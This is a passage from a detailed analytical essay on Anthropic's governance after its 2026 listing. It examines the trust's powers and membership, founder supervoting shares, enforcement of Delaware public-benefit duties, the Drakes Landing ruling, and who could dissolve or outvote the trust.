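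Anthropic's present structure does well on half of the first lesson, because outside investors have little formal power. But the listing strengthened the executives, since the Amodeis belong to the group of founders that now controls the general vote. Directors chosen by the trust could still dismiss the chief executive if they held a majority. But if Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders could then try to win over the employees and overrule the trust. This arrangement does not meet Tallarita's condition that the executives be constrained, though someone who trusts the founders more than the stock market will see it as a second layer of protection for the mission.

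Tallarita also argued that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He argued that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" and that governments have to step in. This would be true even if the trust had perfect legal protection, because Anthropic's trustees have no authority over what OpenAI or Google builds.

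Tallarita still accepted that good corporate governance can help during a transition, much as Anthropic had argued in 2023. He and Anthropic differ more over how long anyone should rely on the arrangement. The paper that Fortune covered also rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but denied that this structure had solved the tension between mission and money.

Tallarita returned to the subject in November 2026, when he discussed the prospectus with Frazier (2026) on a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. They covered the trust, the share classes and what could make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark conflict with profit. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked more bluntly who "actually gets to say no" when safety and profit collide.

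### Whose perspective the trustees bring

A trust with secure powers could still fail if its members didn't recognise a dangerous decision. Anthropic promised trustees with expertise in AI safety, and repeats the promise in its prospectus, which also lists national security, public policy and social enterprise. Stein-Perlman regarded Matheny and Christiano as the two AI safety experts among the original five trustees. When both left, he worried that the trust would not replace them with similar experts.

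Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked in 2026 what perspective the trust reflects. He counted three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, the foreign policy specialist Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well. He saw less sign of a specialist in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or in the danger of losing control of such systems.

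Two other appointments in 2026 change this picture only slightly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January, brought experience in "law, governance, and international affairs" (Anthropic, 2026). Kingston's later list does not include him. In October the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His scientific training may help him judge technical evidence, but astrophysics is not closely related to alignment.

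Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He meant this as a criticism, but the trustees mostly choose directors, and experience of running institutions is useful for that. Readers of Stein-Perlman's post quoted a Responsible Scaling Policy under which a designated officer also sent the board and the trust a quarterly report noting any failures to carry out the policy. Trustees who get such reports don't have to run the tests themselves. A background in economics also doesn't rule out concern about catastrophe. Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

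Still, the criticism is strongest in the case the trust was built for. Suppose managers want to release a model and say its test results are acceptable, but a few researchers disagree. The trustees have to decide whether the directors are handling this well, and a trustee who can't follow the technical argument will tend to defer to the managers. Independent experts are hard to find because people who know the subject well often work for AI companies, governments or research groups that deal with Anthropic. Matheny and Christiano both left the trust over such roles.

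*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about the directors, objecting that at least one chosen by the trust has no visible focus on threats to humanity's survival. It also suggests that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. The law professors Fan and Nguyen would address this gap by changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. That would make safety a permanent part of the board's work, though the committee's effectiveness would depend on its members.

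The trust's membership may matter more over time. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it after that. The trustees choose their own successors, so if few of them understand alignment now, there may be nobody who insists on choosing someone who does.

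## The case that the structure gives control without accountability

Even critics who have no doubt that the trust is powerful are troubled that trustees choose their own successors. They think Anthropic's safeguards do constrain the company, but object that neither the trustees nor the founders answer to the people their mistakes would hurt. Investors would be hurt first, but the public could be too. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI stocks can still suffer in an AI downturn.

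The sceptics think the company is under too little constraint, while these critics think the wrong people constrain it. The sceptics therefore want to make the trust harder for stockholders to dissolve, and the critics want to make that easier. Both would probably like to read the trust agreement, and both have reason to dislike the founders' new voting power, which strengthens the managers and far exceeds the founders' ownership.

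### Trustees who do too much

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, set out this view most fully in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (May 2026). They call people like Anthropic's trustees "guardians" and describe them as "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a chief executive acts for stockholders. The two main ways principals keep an agent in line are replacing the agent and tying the agent's pay to their own fortunes. Neither works well on guardians, because investors can't vote them out and it is hard to tie bonuses to a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity.

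Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much, though they accept that guardians could also do too little by giving in to investors, founders and staff, which is the usual criticism. Suppose Anthropic's trustees believed that a new model was dangerous, and the directors they had elected held it back for a year. Investors would lose a great deal of money. If a rival released an equally capable model in the meantime, customers would go to the rival and the public would be no safer. The trustees would have harmed both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", without losing any money themselves.

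They found only three companies that have given guardians this kind of power over investors, which is too few to show how often such arrangements fail. They argue that two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, ended in double trouble. Fried disclosed having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Fried's harshest criticism was of the directors of Ben & Jerry's, guardians who "could do whatever they wanted" and "couldn't easily be removed" (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*, in Fortune). Fried was less critical of Anthropic, because a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could dissolve the trust, a power *Harvard Law* calls a "kill switch". Fried thought this made the arrangement workable, since trustees who fear dismissal will back off before they go too far. Fried's remaining complaint was about speed, because managers have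 to win over the trust or its directors as well as the investors, which can "throw sand in the gears" in a fast-moving business.

The new share structure took away much of this reassurance. Dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the voting stockholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Fried and Reiter noticed that founders who were willing to give up profit could block the kill switch. They expected new share sales to shrink the founders' holdings and make this less likely, but every founder now has a veto. Outside investors can no longer remove the trustees on their own, so the argument about unaccountable guardians fits Anthropic better now than when Fried and Reiter published it.

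### Votes without money at risk

Advocates of good corporate governance generally want each share to carry one vote. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have fought unequal voting rights for years. They reason that people who would bear a tenth of a loss should have about a tenth of the say. When someone's votes far exceed their ownership, they can make an expensive mistake and leave others to pay for most of it. Nobody else can then remove a founder who was once brilliant but no longer is.

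Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, counting shares it has yet to issue, but their Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote. If they give away 80% of their stock as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have the same control. A decision that then cut the company's value by $100 billion would cost the founders about $2 billion, the other owners about $98 billion, and the trustees nothing. The pledges, which supporters count in the founders' favour, would widen the gap between control and financial stake that these critics complain about.

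This gap is deliberate. Anthropic wanted to help insulate its founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to two people who spoke to The Information for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The "whole purpose" of supervoting shares is to keep founders in control while their economic stake stays low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

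Investors who accept unequal voting rights often ask for an expiry date. The Class F share has no fixed date, but it lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. That could take decades, and the trust's Class T stock never expires.

### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq ordinarily requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose or recommend board candidates. A "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these rules, though it still needs an independent audit committee. The exemption makes some sense, because an owner who can elect any director will get its way whatever an independent committee recommends.

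Anthropic qualifies for an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rule for nominating committees because the trust elects most of the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Such committees usually look for new directors, and the rule is meant to keep managers from picking their own supervisors. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.

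This use of the rule is odd because the trust is supposed to be independent of Anthropic's managers, yet its control of the board allows a manager to take a role that Nasdaq normally reserves for independent directors.

The practical harm may be small, because the trustees elect their four directors whatever the committee thinks, and the founders already control the vote for the other three. A president may also know better than most what skills the board lacks. But Anthropic could have left this seat to an independent director without weakening the trust. The exemption is a good example for the critics because it is hard to see how it protects anyone from unsafe AI.

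### The staggered board

Once the founders' Class F share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Stockholders need two annual meetings to replace a majority of a staggered board like this, rather than the single meeting they need when the whole board is elected annually. A hostile bidder who has bought most of the votes may therefore have to wait more than a year to take control.

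Investors usually dislike this arrangement. Bidders tend to offer more than the market price, and stockholders miss out on that premium if the delay deters a bidder. The delay protects bad managers as well as good ones, and directors who face election only every third year have less reason to listen to stockholders in the years between. Major US companies have largely moved to annual elections this century, according to KSL.

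Anthropic's staggered board will add little while the trust keeps its powers. Even if the other stockholders won all three seats open to them, the trust's four directors could still outvote them. Staggering would matter much more if the trust were gone, which Anthropic's filing provides for. It would then be one of the main obstacles for a buyer who wanted Anthropic's technology but didn't care about its mission. Reuters linked the staggered board to the company's long-standing fear of AI falling into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands.

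The timing fits this purpose. While the founders hold most of the general vote, no hostile bidder can win an election, so the company needs the extra protection only after they leave. Investors who want more say at that point will be held back by the extra protection instead of the founders' votes.

### What unequal votes have done to prices and returns

If investors minded this very much, they would probably pay less for the shares. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compiles data on US public offerings. According to figures Lichtenberg took from that data, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class stock, meaning more than one class of shares, usually so that insiders keep most of the votes. So did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

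Ritter also compared returns over the first three years after an offering. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points.

A gap of more than 21 points is evidence against the claim that unequal votes reliably hurt investors, but it doesn't show that they help. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are very eager to buy, so the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can get them. Three years is also too short to test the concern about founders who stay too long.

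Ritter's figures are better evidence about Anthropic's founders than about its trustees. A typical founder with extra votes still has a fortune tied to the share price, as each of Anthropic's founders does for now. The trustees have no such stake, and most of the dual-class companies in the data had nothing like a trust that elects most of the board. Someone could accept that founder control has been fine for investors and still worry about the power the trustees hold through the Class T stock.

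Analysts writing before the prospectus expected governance to have some effect on Anthropic's share price, but didn't measure it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June, suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst note from the data firm PitchBook, called governance a structural risk and scored the company 8.0 out of 10 on it. Rolfes expected the prospectus to move this score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of the five qualities rated in the note. The unknowns included the future of the trust and whether the Amodeis would get founder control.

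A fall to 5.5, the bottom of that range, would have lowered PitchBook's overall score only from 8.2 to 7.7, because governance counted for a fifth of the total. By contrast, Rolfes thought that a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) below 35% would cut the company's fair value by at least 70%. The governance score also deserves some caution, because the note left open whether Anthropic's "conversion" was complete. That is puzzling for a company whose first charter already stated a public benefit.

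Investors still bought shares in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, about 7% above the $83 offer price.

High demand is compatible with a discount. Investors might have paid $90 or $100 for the same company with ordinary voting rights, but nobody can observe that price. Some buyers, including Google and the chip company Broadcom, also had business reasons to take part because they supply Anthropic with computing equipment or services. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which reduced the financing that Anthropic could later request from it, and Broadcom bought about $1 billion, as Zinner reported. Any discount seems to have been too small to endanger the sale, but we can't conclude much more from the sale.

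### Consent, and which owners to answer to

The simplest reply to these critics is that buyers had fair warning. Anthropic called its governance structure "novel" on the cover of its prospectus and directed readers to a section on the structure's risks. It also asked existing stockholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and they presumably agreed, since the structure took effect.

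This is a good answer to a fund manager who read the filing and bought the shares anyway. It is a weaker answer to someone whose retirement savings are in an index fund, which buys whatever enters the index, and it doesn't answer members of the public who never bought a share. Equal voting rights wouldn't help them either, because people without shares would still have no votes. Fried and Reiter, who write mainly from the investors' side, accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, given how little governments can do to regulate such fast-moving technology.

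Supporters of the trust can also accept the charge and argue that Anthropic should be less accountable to its owners if the danger is owners who want quick profits. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", he said, as NPR reported. Directors would find that promise harder to keep if stockholders could remove them for keeping it.

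But the design weakens long-term shareholders as well as short-term ones. A pension fund that plans to hold Anthropic for thirty years gets the same weak vote per share as a trader who sells the same day, even though the fund's members will have to live with AI's effects on the world. Some companies elsewhere give extra votes to shares that the same investor has held for several years. A similar rule at Anthropic would have reduced short-term pressure and still left somebody outside the company able to object. It would also have made the mission depend on those investors' willingness to give up profit, which Anthropic set up the trust to avoid.

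## Whether the public-benefit duty can be enforced

Anthropic tells buyers of its shares that its directors must balance profit against other people's interests. The value of that promise depends partly on who could sue the directors for breaking it. The rules are in *Public Benefit Corporations*, eight short sections of corporate law in the Delaware Code.

### What directors have to do

Section 362 requires the charter of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost anything qualifies, since a benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative one, on some group or interest other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Anthropic's stated benefit easily meets this test and is broad enough to fit very different strategies, including building powerful models as fast as rivals do.

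Section 365 requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so makes money for stockholders. A PBC's directors can help others at stockholders' expense without having to claim that doing so will make stockholders money.

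The same section makes this duty very hard to breach. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This means directors have to look into the matter, have no personal conflict of interest, and avoid absurd decisions. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict.

Directors who failed to balance the three interests would probably not owe damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty, and most large companies use this option. Under section 365, a failure to balance the interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the PBC's charter provides otherwise.

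Suppose some of Anthropic's researchers warn that a new model could help people make biological weapons. The directors read the warning, hear from managers who think the safeguards are good enough, and vote to release the model because a competitor is about to launch one. To win in court, a stockholder would have to show that the directors hadn't informed themselves, had a conflict of interest, or had done something no sensible person would approve. It wouldn't be enough that the court would have chosen differently. Directors who instead delayed the model for a year and lost billions of dollars would get the same protection.

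### Who can sue

Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. A worker who loses a job to AI, or the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, may have claims under other laws but can't sue Anthropic's directors for striking the wrong balance. This part of the code also doesn't give any regulator or other public official the job of enforcing the duty, so enforcement is left to the stockholders.

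Stockholders need a minimum holding to sue over how directors balance the public benefit against other interests. Open Casebook, a collection of law school teaching materials, notes that Delaware sets no such minimum for derivative suits (those a stockholder brings on the company's behalf) at conventional companies. The legislature therefore made the public-benefit duty harder to enforce than the duties directors already had.

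Section 367 sets the minimum at 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings to reach it.

Listing greatly changed the size of the holding needed to sue Anthropic. At the Series G valuation of $380 billion, a 2% holding was worth about $7.6 billion, if all shares are treated as equally valuable. A Series G investor with an average stake of about 0.2% would have needed nine others like it. Amazon and Google could each have qualified alone if their stakes were already close to what they held at the listing, because the statute counts shares, not votes. Both also do a great deal of business with Anthropic, which gives them a reason to complain privately rather than sue.

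Since November, $2 million in shares has been enough to meet the threshold, which was about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. The minimum fell by a factor of 3,800 between February and the listing. Without the dollar alternative, it would have been 2% of the roughly 13.3 billion shares, worth about $22 billion. A hundred people with $20,000 in shares each can now meet the threshold together, as can a small foundation or a single well-paid employee.

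The trustees almost certainly can't sue to enforce the public-benefit duty that the trust was set up to support, because the trust's single Class T share is neither 2% of the total nor worth $2 million. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds enough shares to sue, but it seems very unlikely to sue Anthropic's board because Anthropic owns it.

A suit is therefore much more likely than it was in February, and the most likely plaintiffs are investors who have lost money. If a long safety delay cut the share price, thousands of shareholders would have losses to sue over, and lawyers would have a large claim to pursue. As with suits against the trustees, investors would have no financial reason to object to a reckless release that raised the price.

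There are two exceptions. If a release went badly enough to crash the shares, investors would have a financial reason to argue that the directors had neglected the public. That suit would come too late to prevent the harm, though the prospect of it might make directors more careful. The other exception is a stockholder who cares about the mission, such as an employee or a charity worried about AI. Such a plaintiff would probably want a court order to stop a release more than damages, and would have to sue quickly. Delaware also requires plaintiffs in a derivative suit to have owned stock at the time of the conduct they complain about, so a charity that learned of a reckless decision after the vote couldn't buy $2 million of shares and then sue over it.

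### The first ruling on a PBC's directors

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. On 29 July 2026, its Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes, issued its first written ruling on what PBC directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes hands. Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe the case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

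MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered new financing that would raise their combined holding of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better terms elsewhere, and accepted the deal. Other stockholders sued because they thought the committee should have got more for them.

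Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule doesn't apply to a PBC, because its directors can't both pursue only the highest price and balance it against other interests. He then dismissed the suit under section 365. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for a better price, not how it had weighed the other interests. According to Dechert, a law firm on the winning side, the dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again.

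This ruling supports Gadinis's view that Twitter's board could have considered the public's interests if Twitter had been a PBC. A higher court could still disagree, but for now a PBC's directors have good legal support for turning down the highest bid.

*Drakes Landing* is much weaker evidence that PBC status helps the public. Nobody in the case argued that the committee had neglected students, and Greco and Guarnera don't say that the committee accepted a worse price for the students' sake. The law protected directors who were trying to rescue a company from its debts. Critics who want boards to answer to investors could fairly cite the case as one in which PBC status helped defeat a purely financial complaint. The directors might well have won anyway, since Cook wrote that a separate protection, which also covers conventional companies, would "almost certainly" have led to the same result.

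A better-prepared plaintiff might have more success. Cook left open whether courts should look more closely at a sale of control by a PBC and ask if the directors' balance was within a reasonable range. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, a memo published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, noted that Cook suggested this committee would have passed such a test too. The law firm Akerman noted that the court repeatedly faulted the plaintiffs for not getting the company's internal records before they sued. Delaware stockholders can demand certain records if they have a proper purpose. Minutes showing that a board had never discussed safety before releasing a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence than anything the MPower stockholders had.

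### The report to stockholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

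Anthropic does more than this minimum. It published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and in the foreword Daniela Amodei promises a new one every year. The report ends with commentary from the trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree with the company in public.

Anthropic assesses itself against five goals. The first, according to the web page for its *Public Benefit Report*, is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The others cover safety rules for the whole industry, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits widely. Amodei acknowledges that no company could achieve all of these alone. It would be hard to show in court that directors had fallen short of goals like these, because progress depends so much on governments and other developers.

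Amodei's examples are mostly of people doing useful things with Claude. Security teams used it to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These benefits are real, but they come from people using the product, which is also how Anthropic earns its revenue. A stockholder would learn more about whether the directors were balancing profit against public benefit from a list of profitable things they had decided not to do.

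Kreps, the Cornell professor, worried that people who work on AI are so convinced they are helping humanity that they may not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Gadinis was more hopeful, telling Ortutay that a listed company faces many more questions from investors and has good reason to answer them. He thought this scrutiny could be as effective as the other safeguards in Anthropic's structure. That seems plausible for questions about risk and spending, but investors have less reason to ask about harms that would never affect the share price.

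### Giving up the status

A PBC can stop being one by amending its charter, and Delaware made this easier in 2020. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required two thirds of the stockholder vote for a PBC to drop its status. The legislature removed that requirement, so the general rule for charter amendments now applies. The board must propose the change, and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it.

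A company can set a higher threshold for dropping PBC status in its own charter, but there is little sign that Anthropic did so before its listing. AI Lab Watch examined the charter in 2024 and reported no special rule for dropping that status like the ones that protect the trust, and loops mentioned none in the charter in force in early October 2026. Anthropic has since amended its charter to create the new classes of stock, and could have added such a rule then.

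If the ordinary rule applies, the founders' 50.1% of the vote is enough for stockholder approval. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would also have needed about a third of the votes held by everyone else. Public investors can neither force Anthropic to give up its public-benefit status nor stop the founders from approving the change. The board must still propose the amendment, so trust-elected directors could block it if they held a majority and voted together. The legal duty to the public therefore lasts as long as either the founders or a majority of the directors want to keep it.

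Anthropic would have little reason to drop its public-benefit status just to make more money, because the statute already lets directors weigh profit heavily. A buyer might want to drop it to reassure its own investors, and the founders might want to if they fell out with the trust, but neither seems likely soon.

Other listed PBCs are a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. Veeva is the most useful of these because one could compare its conduct before and after it became a PBC in 2021, having gone public as a conventional company in 2013. But even a clear change would be weak evidence about Anthropic, because Veeva's directors don't have to decide whether to hold back a product that might help someone start an epidemic, and a company that rarely has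 to choose between its mission and large profits can meet its duty without giving up much money.

### A shield, and possibly a nudge

PBC status mainly protects directors who already want to put the mission first, and does little to compel those who don't. For example, it protects the choice to create the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. A conventional board that committed 5% of a company this size to the public good would have to explain how stockholders would benefit, whereas Anthropic's board can justify the fund by its benefit to the public. But the statute did not require Anthropic to create the fund, and a board that had kept the shares for investors would have been just as safe in court.

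*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compares Google, whose parent is a conventional corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds that all three resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money. If a conventional company and two PBCs behave alike, the legal form must have little effect. "Any" is probably too strong, though, given the size of Anthropic's fund. Companies are also hard to compare by the risky products they decided not to release, because outsiders rarely hear about those.

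The best reply is that section 365 says directors "shall" consider the public, which makes it a requirement. After *Drakes Landing*, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that directors "can and must" balance all three interests. Since the protection covers only informed decisions, directors who never ask how a model might hurt people risk losing it. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to inform themselves about each of the three interests and record this in their minutes. A board that followed this advice would see the researchers' warnings and leave a record that stockholders might later obtain, so a director who is unsure about a release may find it harder to approve.

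This reply is right about procedure, and procedure can change decisions, but it doesn't help much against directors who read every warning carefully and then choose the money. For those cases supporters have to rely on the trust. The trustees can elect directors who care enough about safety to turn down the money, and PBC status lets those directors do so without much fear of losing a lawsuit. Without that protection, they could be legally bound to accept the kind of offer that Twitter's board accepted. So the status may matter more to Anthropic than to a PBC whose investors elect the whole board, provided that the trustees choose such directors and can keep them in place.

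## Who can overrule or dissolve the trust

The trustees can keep their directors in place only as long as the trust keeps its Class T stock and the rights that come with it. Someone who wanted to overrule the trustees could try to dissolve the trust, rewrite its rights, or outvote or block the directors it elects. The listing in November 2026 changed the rules for all of these. It moved power over the trust from investors to the seven co-founders and gave employees a say over one of the trust's four seats.

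### The failsafe provisions

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes to the trust with either the board or the other stockholders. Because the design was untested, the company also added failsafe provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues described these provisions as protecting stockholders against what the trustees might do. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections to the design later.

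Anthropic left out the vote thresholds, but AI Lab Watch found a set of them in the 2024 charter. Stockholders could approve a change to the trust either in one vote across all the voting stock or in three separate votes among the founders, the Series A investors and the other preferred investors. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to fill a majority of the board.

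| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Single vote:** all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate votes:** founders' common stock | A majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

These counts excluded non-voting stock and the trust's own shares. The Series G round closed about three months after the thresholds rose, so the lower thresholds never applied to its buyers. People usually quote the 85% figure, which the Financial Times reported in September 2026, but stockholders who fell short of it could still have tried the separate votes.

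The founders could probably have blocked both the separate votes and the single vote. Each holds about 240 million shares, so 75% of the founders' stock meant six of the seven founders, and any two could block the separate votes. Blocking the single vote required more than 15% of the voting stock. The founders' combined 1.7 billion shares were at least 17% of the voting stock at the listing, excluding the 28% of the company that Amazon and Google own without votes. Their percentage was probably higher before the offering added new shares.

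This weakens the fear that outside investors could strip the trust of its powers in response to an unpopular decision. That fear was more reasonable before November 2025, when 75% of all votes was enough to remove those powers. If the founders held less than a quarter of the votes at that time, the other stockholders could have done it without the founders, but only if nearly all the other stockholders agreed.

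The Series G investors could neither remove the trust nor protect it on their own. They bought about 7.9% of the company. If all their shares carried votes, and non-voting stock made up about as much of the company as it did at the listing, they had about 11% of the votes (7.9 ÷ 0.72). That is far below the 85% needed to remove the trust in a single vote, and also below the 15% needed to block that vote. Theirs was the largest round up to then, so they may have held more than a quarter of the preferred stock outside Series A, which would have let them block the separate votes. The other stockholders could still have used the single vote. Series G investors would therefore have needed the founders' help to remove the trust, but only allies with about another 4% of the votes to protect it.

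### The charter's protection for Class T stock

Stockholders who reached the threshold still couldn't change the trust's rights in the charter by themselves, because three quarters of the board also had to agree. That meant four directors on a board of five or six on a board of seven, so two directors could block a change in either case. Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, the two trust-elected directors in early February 2026, already had enough votes to do this, so the trust's charter rights were fairly safe well before its directors held a majority.

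According to loops, converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. AI Lab Watch noticed a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic to weaken the holder of Class T stock for as long as the stock existed. Together, these rules would prevent anyone from using the charter to take away the trust's powers without its consent. It would then be unclear why the charter set a threshold for changing those powers. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch called this reading "crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.

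If that reading was right after all, the failsafe in effect had to be in the trust agreement, and the charter's 85% may not have been the threshold that applied. Outsiders couldn't compare the charter with the trust agreement until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits that Rijo lists. Their publication, about three weeks before the company priced its shares, met one of the main demands in the dispute over secrecy.

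Anthropic had also amended the charter in September 2026 to prepare for the listing. On 17 September it merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, according to Lichtenberg. This made no difference to the trust, because the one share elects the same directors as the thousand did. loops called the September changes uninteresting and correctly expected that a more important amendment, just before the offering closed, would give the founders their special votes.

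### Outvoting the trust's directors

Before the listing, the private voting agreement might have limited the trust's choice of directors. The charter also relied on that agreement to define who counted as a founder under the failsafe provisions, so a reader of the charter alone couldn't be certain whose stock made up the founders' 75%.

The trust's directors also faced limits on the board. Under earlier versions of the charter, according to loops, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred stockholders. A majority elected by the trust would have fallen just short with three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), and would have needed the investors' director or one of the Amodeis to agree.

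A private agreement with investors listed the decisions this rule covered. If the list included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's majority was much weaker than it looked. By early October 2026 the charter no longer contained the rule, though loops thought the investors' director probably still had some powers under the private agreement.

The chief executive's tie-breaking vote was a more practical obstacle. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei got a second vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. A full board of seven could tie only if someone abstained or was absent, but Kreps's departure in May 2026 left three of the trust's directors and three others. If the trust's directors had then wanted to delay a model and the others had not, Amodei could have decided the matter in favour of release, by four votes to three.

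He presumably couldn't have used the second vote to save his own job, because he would have had a conflict of interest. But he wouldn't have needed it, since a motion to dismiss him would fail on a tied vote.

In this case nobody had overruled the trust. It had the right to fill the fourth seat and end the tie without anyone else's permission, yet the seat was still vacant in late October, five months after Kreps left. The trustees may have had good reasons, such as looking for someone willing to join just before a public offering, but the vacancy still left the trust without a majority, just as a hostile vote would have.

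### Five classes of stock

The offering replaced the division between common and preferred stock with five classes of common stock. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus sets out their rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
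| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers ordinary stockholder business, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose, but it doesn't fill the trust's four seats. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as if they were parts of one total. The founders can win every general vote and still have no say in who fills most of the trust's seats.

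New Class A shares don't reduce the founders' percentage either. If Amazon and Google sold all their Class N stock to unrelated buyers, it would turn into Class A stock and gain votes, increasing the number of voting shares by almost 40%. Existing Class A holders would lose more than a quarter of their voting weight, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1%.

The seven founders also hold at least 17% of the Class A votes, or nearly 9% of the general vote. If they all vote together, they have about 59%, and everyone else has about 41% rather than the 49.9% assigned to Class A.

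### How the founders' share works

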